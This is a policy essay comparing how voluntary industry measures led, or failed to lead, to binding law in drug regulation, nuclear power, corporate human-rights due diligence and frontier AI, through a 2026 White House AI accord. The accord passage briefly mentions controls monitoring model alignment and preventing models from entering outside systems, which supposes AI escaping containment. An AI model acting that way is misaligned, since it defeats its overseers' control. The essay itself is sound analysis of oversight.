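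In the autumn of 1937 the Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and nobody had tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The American Medical Association's council had never accepted the product, but Massengill could sell it without the council's approval. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the label called it an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

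Congress then added a requirement that the stalled bill had lacked. Under the law of June 1938, a company had to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This first version of American drug licensing let the company go ahead if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

The AMA ended its acceptance programme in 1955. Four years later Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug prices. His inquiry led to a bill, which other senators had weakened by the summer of 1962. The press then reported how close the United States had come to the thalidomide disaster. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte et al., 2025) states that thalidomide, a sedative sold in many other countries, caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American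 market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more data.

Congress passed a stronger law that October. Companies now had to wait for the FDA's approval and show that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement came from an existing debate about overpriced and useless drugs, not from thalidomide, which worked as a sedative but harmed babies. The thalidomide disaster persuaded enough members of Congress to vote for the law.

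Both the 1938 and 1962 drug laws were already pending as bills when the disasters happened. The AMA's voluntary program had shown that experts could review drugs systematically, but it failed to prevent a disaster because the company responsible did not take part.

### How nuclear licensing began

Nuclear power in the United States had no voluntary stage. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel, so there was no private industry to regulate itself. A new act in 1954 let companies build and run reactors if they had a licence.

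The government introduced licensing because it wanted private money and expertise to develop nuclear power quickly, partly to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and Britain, and not in response to an accident. For companies, licensing loosened a ban, which helps explain why they accepted such strict control. The preparation for licensing came from the state, which had been running reactors for more than a decade and had used an expert committee to review their safety since 1947. The industry's main voluntary body, INPO, was founded 25 years after licensing began.

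### Why these histories cannot settle the question

Aviation, drugs and nuclear power all ended up with licensing, so none of them could be a case in which voluntary measures prevented it. Suppose 30 industries adopt voluntary measures and ten later get a binding law. Someone who studies only those ten will find voluntary measures before every law, and may conclude that the measures help bring about binding law. But without the measures, 15 of the 30 might have got a law, or only five, and it is impossible to tell which from the ten cases alone, because they leave out the industries where no law passed.

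A historian studying a failed bill may find that its opponents cited a voluntary code. But opponents often use any argument available, and the bill might have failed without the code. If companies pre-empt a law completely, as in the model, nobody campaigns for it and there may be no bill to study.

Voluntary measures can also come before a law without helping to bring it about, because a growing threat of regulation both makes companies adopt such measures and makes a law more likely. The AMA's council reviewed drugs for more than thirty years before Congress required safety evidence. The council may have prepared the law by teaching officials how to review drugs, or delayed it by reassuring legislators that somebody was already reviewing them, and the dates fit either explanation.

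Better evidence would come from comparing similar states or countries where voluntary programmes began at different times for reasons unrelated to the threat of a law. Such cases are hard to find, because that threat is one of the main reasons companies start the programmes.

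## From voluntary to binding rules in human rights and in AI

Human-rights due diligence and frontier AI both started with voluntary rules and later acquired some binding ones. Neither case has a comparison group, but both are recent and well documented. At each step, we can see who cited voluntary practice as a reason for or against legislation, and what else was happening.

### The binding text that failed

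The Guiding Principles grew out of a failed attempt at binding rules. In August 2003 an expert panel advising the UN Commission on Human Rights approved draft norms for companies. Within their "sphere of influence", companies would have had much the same duties as states to protect human rights. The UN would have monitored companies, and they would have owed reparations to people they harmed.

Amnesty International and other campaign groups supported the norms. The International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organisation of Employers opposed them, arguing that they passed governments' duties on to business and that voluntary schemes were better. In April 2004 the commission, whose members were governments, declared that it had not asked for the draft and that the draft had no legal standing.

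The business groups used voluntary schemes to argue against a binding text, as the delay account predicts. But governments had their own reason to reject it, since the experts had drafted new duties in international law without negotiating them with states.

The commission asked for a special representative in 2005, and Ruggie, who was appointed, dropped the norms. The Guiding Principles create no new legal duties for companies, which helps explain why the Human Rights Council could endorse them without a vote in 2011. Governments had already rejected a binding instrument, so the Guiding Principles did not displace one that was about to pass.

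### Three national laws

After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in April 2013, searchers found French retailers' labels in the rubble. French legislators introduced a bill that November. Its first version presumed a parent company liable for harm in its supply chain unless the company could show that it had taken care. The government opposed reversing the burden of proof, and the law parliament passed in 2017 requires victims to prove that the company was at fault. The sponsors cited the Guiding Principles, but the bill would have been much harder to pass without Rana Plaza.

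Parliament also wanted fines of up to €10 million, or €30 million where harm resulted. The Constitutional Council struck them out because terms such as "human rights" were too vague to support penalties. This is one drawback of copying voluntary guidance into law. The Guiding Principles use broad terms so that any company can apply them, but a law needs precise terms to impose penalties.

In 2016 the German government set a voluntary target for at least half of companies with more than 500 employees to have human-rights due diligence in place by 2020. The coalition formed in 2018 agreed to legislate if voluntary action fell short. A government survey in 2020 found that only 13% to 17% of companies met the standard. Parliament passed a law in June 2021, after more than 40 companies had publicly asked for one.

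Germany provides the best evidence in either human rights or AI that a voluntary stage can prepare for a law, because the government set a measurable target and politicians announced in advance what would follow if companies missed it. Even so, the law took effect six years after the government set the target.

Norway's parliament also passed its Transparency Act in June 2021. The Act requires due diligence in accordance with the OECD guidelines, so voluntary guidance now defines a legal duty.

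| | France, 2017 | Germany, 2021 | Norway, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | At least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | At least 3,000 employees in Germany from 2023, and 1,000 from 2024 | Any two of 50 employees, sales of 70 million kroner and assets of 35 million kroner |
| Main duty | Publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" | Check the company's own business and direct suppliers, and others if there are signs of abuse | Carry out due diligence and answer questions from the public |
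| Enforcement | Courts, if someone with an interest sues | A federal office, with fines of up to 2% of turnover for large companies | The consumer authority |
| New right for victims to sue | Yes | No | No |

### What the French courts have required

More than six years passed before a French court ruled on the substance of a vigilance plan. In 2019 campaigners sued the oil company TotalEnergies over a project in Uganda and Tanzania. The parties spent two years disputing which court should hear the case. In February 2023 a judge dismissed it without deciding whether the plan was adequate, because the campaigners' claims had changed since their formal notice to the company.

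The first ruling on substance came in December 2023, against the postal company La Poste. A trade union had sued over subcontractors that employed undocumented workers. The Paris court found La Poste's risk map too general to show which risks needed priority. It ordered the company to draw up a more precise map, use it to assess subcontractors, set up an alert system after consulting unions, and publish a genuine scheme for monitoring its measures. But it refused to order the specific safeguards the union wanted, reasoning that a judge can't take the company's place in designing them. An appeals court upheld the ruling in June 2025.

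French judges can therefore reject a risk assessment that lacks the detail to guide anyone, which is an improvement on a voluntary code. But the court examined the quality of La Poste's process and left the choice of safeguards to the company. A judge who applied the same approach to an AI developer could order it to rank its risks properly but would have little basis for ordering it to withhold a model.

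### The EU directive and its reduction

By 2020, supporters of an EU-wide law could point to evidence that voluntary due diligence was limited. In a study for the European Commission that year, just over a third of responding businesses said their due diligence covered all human-rights and environmental risks. Companies operating across Europe also had a reason to want one set of rules, because national laws differed. The EU adopted its due-diligence directive in June 2024.

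Legislators began cutting back the directive before any company had to comply. An amendment in April 2025 postponed the deadlines by a year. The Council of the EU approved a much larger amendment on 24 February 2026, according to *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026), a post by EAPIL, an association of specialists in cross-border private law. The table combines the original terms with the changes described in the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* and in *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus*, an analysis by the environmental law organisation ClientEarth.

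| | Adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion |
| Deadline for national laws | 26 July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From 26 July 2029 |
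| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% |
| Liability to victims | EU-wide rules | National rules |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |

The companies still covered are roughly those that the original law would have applied to first, in July 2027, but it will now apply to them two years later. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine has dropped from at least €500 million to €300 million.

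The change to liability may matter more to victims. The 2024 version required every member state to let them sue a company that had intentionally or negligently failed in its duties, even where foreign law would normally govern the case. This was important because a European court hearing a claim about a factory in Bangladesh will usually apply Bangladeshi law. Member states may now decide whether to override foreign law and whether unions and campaign groups can sue on victims' behalf. Where national law makes a company liable for failing in its due diligence, victims must still be able to get full compensation. According to EAPIL's *EP's First Reading* (2025), the Commission must later reconsider whether the EU needs liability rules of its own.

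The amendment also requires less effort from companies. They start with a general survey of where harm is most likely, using only reasonably available information, and then look closely at the worst areas. According to the preamble, companies that comply may still miss some harms and will not be penalized for it. However, a separate article requires companies to remedy harm they have caused, alone or jointly.

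The amendment also bars member states from going further than the directive on its core duties, such as identifying harm and acting on it, and allows them to weaken existing laws to match its scope. They can still set tougher due-diligence rules for specific products, services or situations, but not for a whole sector.

Large AI developers could fall within the directive if they sell enough in Europe. It would mostly concern how they obtain data, labour and chips. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, reviews more than a dozen enacted and pending due-diligence laws and concludes that some apply to AI companies but leave notable gaps. Downstream, the directive covers only business partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, so it would not cover a customer who used a model to build a weapon.

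Voluntary programmes do not seem to have caused the reduction. The preamble cites a report on European competitiveness that called the due-diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". The 2024 European elections had also moved the Parliament to the right, and in November 2025 the centre-right group passed its version of the cuts with votes from parties further right. Neither account of voluntary measures covers this case, in which legislators weakened a binding law before it applied to anyone.

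### Twelve years of treaty talks

Some governments never accepted the Guiding Principles as a substitute for binding international law. In June 2014 Ecuador and South Africa persuaded the Human Rights Council to open treaty negotiations, by a vote of 20 to 14 with 13 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Germany voted against. The United States used the voluntary text as an argument against a binding one, saying the talks would undermine work on the Guiding Principles.

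Drafts of the treaty would require states to make due diligence compulsory and give victims better access to courts. Negotiators were still working through the text at their eleventh session, in October 2025, and governments have not adopted it. Even if they did, it would bind only the states that ratified it, and many large companies have their headquarters in countries that opposed the talks.

The Guiding Principles only partly explain the opposition. Governments also disagreed about whether the treaty should cover all companies or only multinationals, and those whose countries had many multinationals had an economic reason to resist. France voted against, but three years later its parliament passed a binding law of its own.

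### Soft law that hardened, or lost years

On one reading, the Guiding Principles worked as their supporters hoped. Governments had rejected binding norms in 2004, and by 2017 some were passing binding laws that used the Principles' concepts. Ruggie had warned that treaty negotiations would be slow and could undermine quicker measures, and the talks have been slow.

Critics can answer that almost 26 years will separate the draft norms from the date when companies must comply with the EU directive. The directive imposes only a duty of effort on very large companies, while the norms would have covered all businesses and required reparations. Legislators who begin with a voluntary management process are likely to end up with a compulsory version of that process.

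The supporters have the better case on whether any law would exist, since no binding alternative had enough support in 2004. But the treaty talks don't prove them right, because the treaty's opponents used the Guiding Principles against it. The critics are more persuasive about what the laws contain. French legislators gave up the reversed burden of proof and the EU gave up its common liability rules, both of which would have made the laws cover more than a company's own process.

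### From company promises to state law

The move from voluntary to binding rules has been much faster in AI. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily committed to the White House that they would test models before release, partly with independent experts, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on their systems' abilities and limits. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as steps companies could take immediately while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action".

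In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.

The companies kept their promises unevenly. Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded sixteen signatories on their public conduct in 2025. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. A company might have better security than it discloses, but outsiders could not tell.

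At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, and they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. According to METR, twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025.

California turned this practice into law in September 2025, 26 months after the first White House commitments. The legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had voluntarily established such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it formalised what leading developers already did. New York and Illinois later used the same template.

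This is strong evidence for the preparation account, because legislators could require a document that companies already knew how to write. But they did not require the promise to stop, so a company that follows its published framework complies with SB 53 whether or not the framework contains one.

Other factors shaped the law at least as much. Legislators had learned from the governor's 2024 veto of a stricter bill what he would not sign. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, leaving California free to act. The lack of a federal statute also gave states a reason to write their own.

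Internationally, voluntary commitments have not led steadily to binding ones. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", and contrasts this with the focus on safety at the first summit in Britain in 2023.

### 29 September 2026

The summer's incidents put Congress under pressure to act. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that in mid-September industry leaders were themselves asking for regulation, but Trump and Congress were in no hurry. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward but asked for binding standards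 set by the government.

The main Senate negotiations had already stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had no agreement on a bill, so the committee could not vote on one before the November elections. His comments appeared before dawn on 29 September in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

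Later that day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected, so the bill did not pass.

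After a White House lunch with technology executives, several cabinet members and House Speaker Mike Johnson, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump wants people to use instead of "artificial intelligence", and he signed an order that day requiring federal agencies to use it, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

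Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from entering outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
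3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers training as well as release, which is where the summer's incidents happened. But it sets no level of safety and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them.

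The text says that over time it "may make sense to codify" the steps, which leaves room for a law. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, treated the matter as settled, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Why Cruz objected

Cruz told the Senate that Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that he would prefer a role for independent judges. He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and warned against legislating hastily or behind closed doors. He also said he was still working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with Klobuchar and the Senate's majority leader, John Thune. These stated reasons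 differ from the explanation that companies signed the voluntary accord to stop the bill.

The timing supports Cruz's stated reasons, though they may not be his real ones. The Senate talks had stalled before the signing, and the White House released the accord only after he had objected. He had been trying to override state AI laws for about two years. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that Congress lacked a consensus and that Trump opposed regulation. Senators may have known that an accord was coming, but Warner's request would very probably have failed without it.

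The evidence of delay is stronger in the House. When asked about legislation, Johnson did not commit to writing any and instead praised the industry's statement of principles, with its internal controls and layers of review. This is how voluntary action would relieve pressure for a law. But Johnson already opposed new regulation, so the accord may only have given him a better way to explain his opposition.

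Not every Republican took the same view. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina suggested that the industry start a process by working out what rules it could accept, perhaps with some kind of certification. His suggestion is close to the preparation account. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri argued in a newspaper that day for mandatory testing before deployment.

### Deadlines in December

In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

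By the end of December, each company is to set up its own safety team, hire an outside auditor and say how and when it will introduce technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will try to have independent board members meet to check that it is following the accord.

The accord's dates make it easier to check whether companies comply, for example whether they have an auditor on 1 January. But the five commitments remain voluntary, none is to publish the auditors' findings, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will set the minimum standards for their own controls, so an auditor could approve a weak system that works as designed.

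Germany's voluntary programme also had a deadline, but German politicians had promised a law if companies missed it. The SI Force has announced no such consequence. The accord could still help prepare for a law by creating demand for auditors, whom several bills in Congress would need. It could also hinder a law if the companies later argued that their own minimum standards were sufficient.

So far the accord has not stopped legislators from proposing stricter rules. The MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act both appeared in the same week as the SI Force meeting. These proposals count against a strong version of the delay account, but they don't show that the accord helped, because the incidents had continued and the elections had given sponsors a new reason to set out their plans.

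The November elections ended Republican control of Congress, effective 3 January 2027. That improves the prospects of a binding law, but has little to do with voluntary commitments. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so any law will probably need support from both parties.

State laws will be central to that bargain. They give developers a reason to accept a federal statute, because one national rule is easier to follow than several different ones. Cruz wants a federal standard to address the state laws, while ARI and its allies want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed. In Europe, differing national laws helped to produce the due-diligence directive, and the EU then cut the directive's requirements while tightening the limits on stricter national rules. If Congress overrode the state AI laws and later weakened its own, developers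 could end up with fewer binding duties than they have now.
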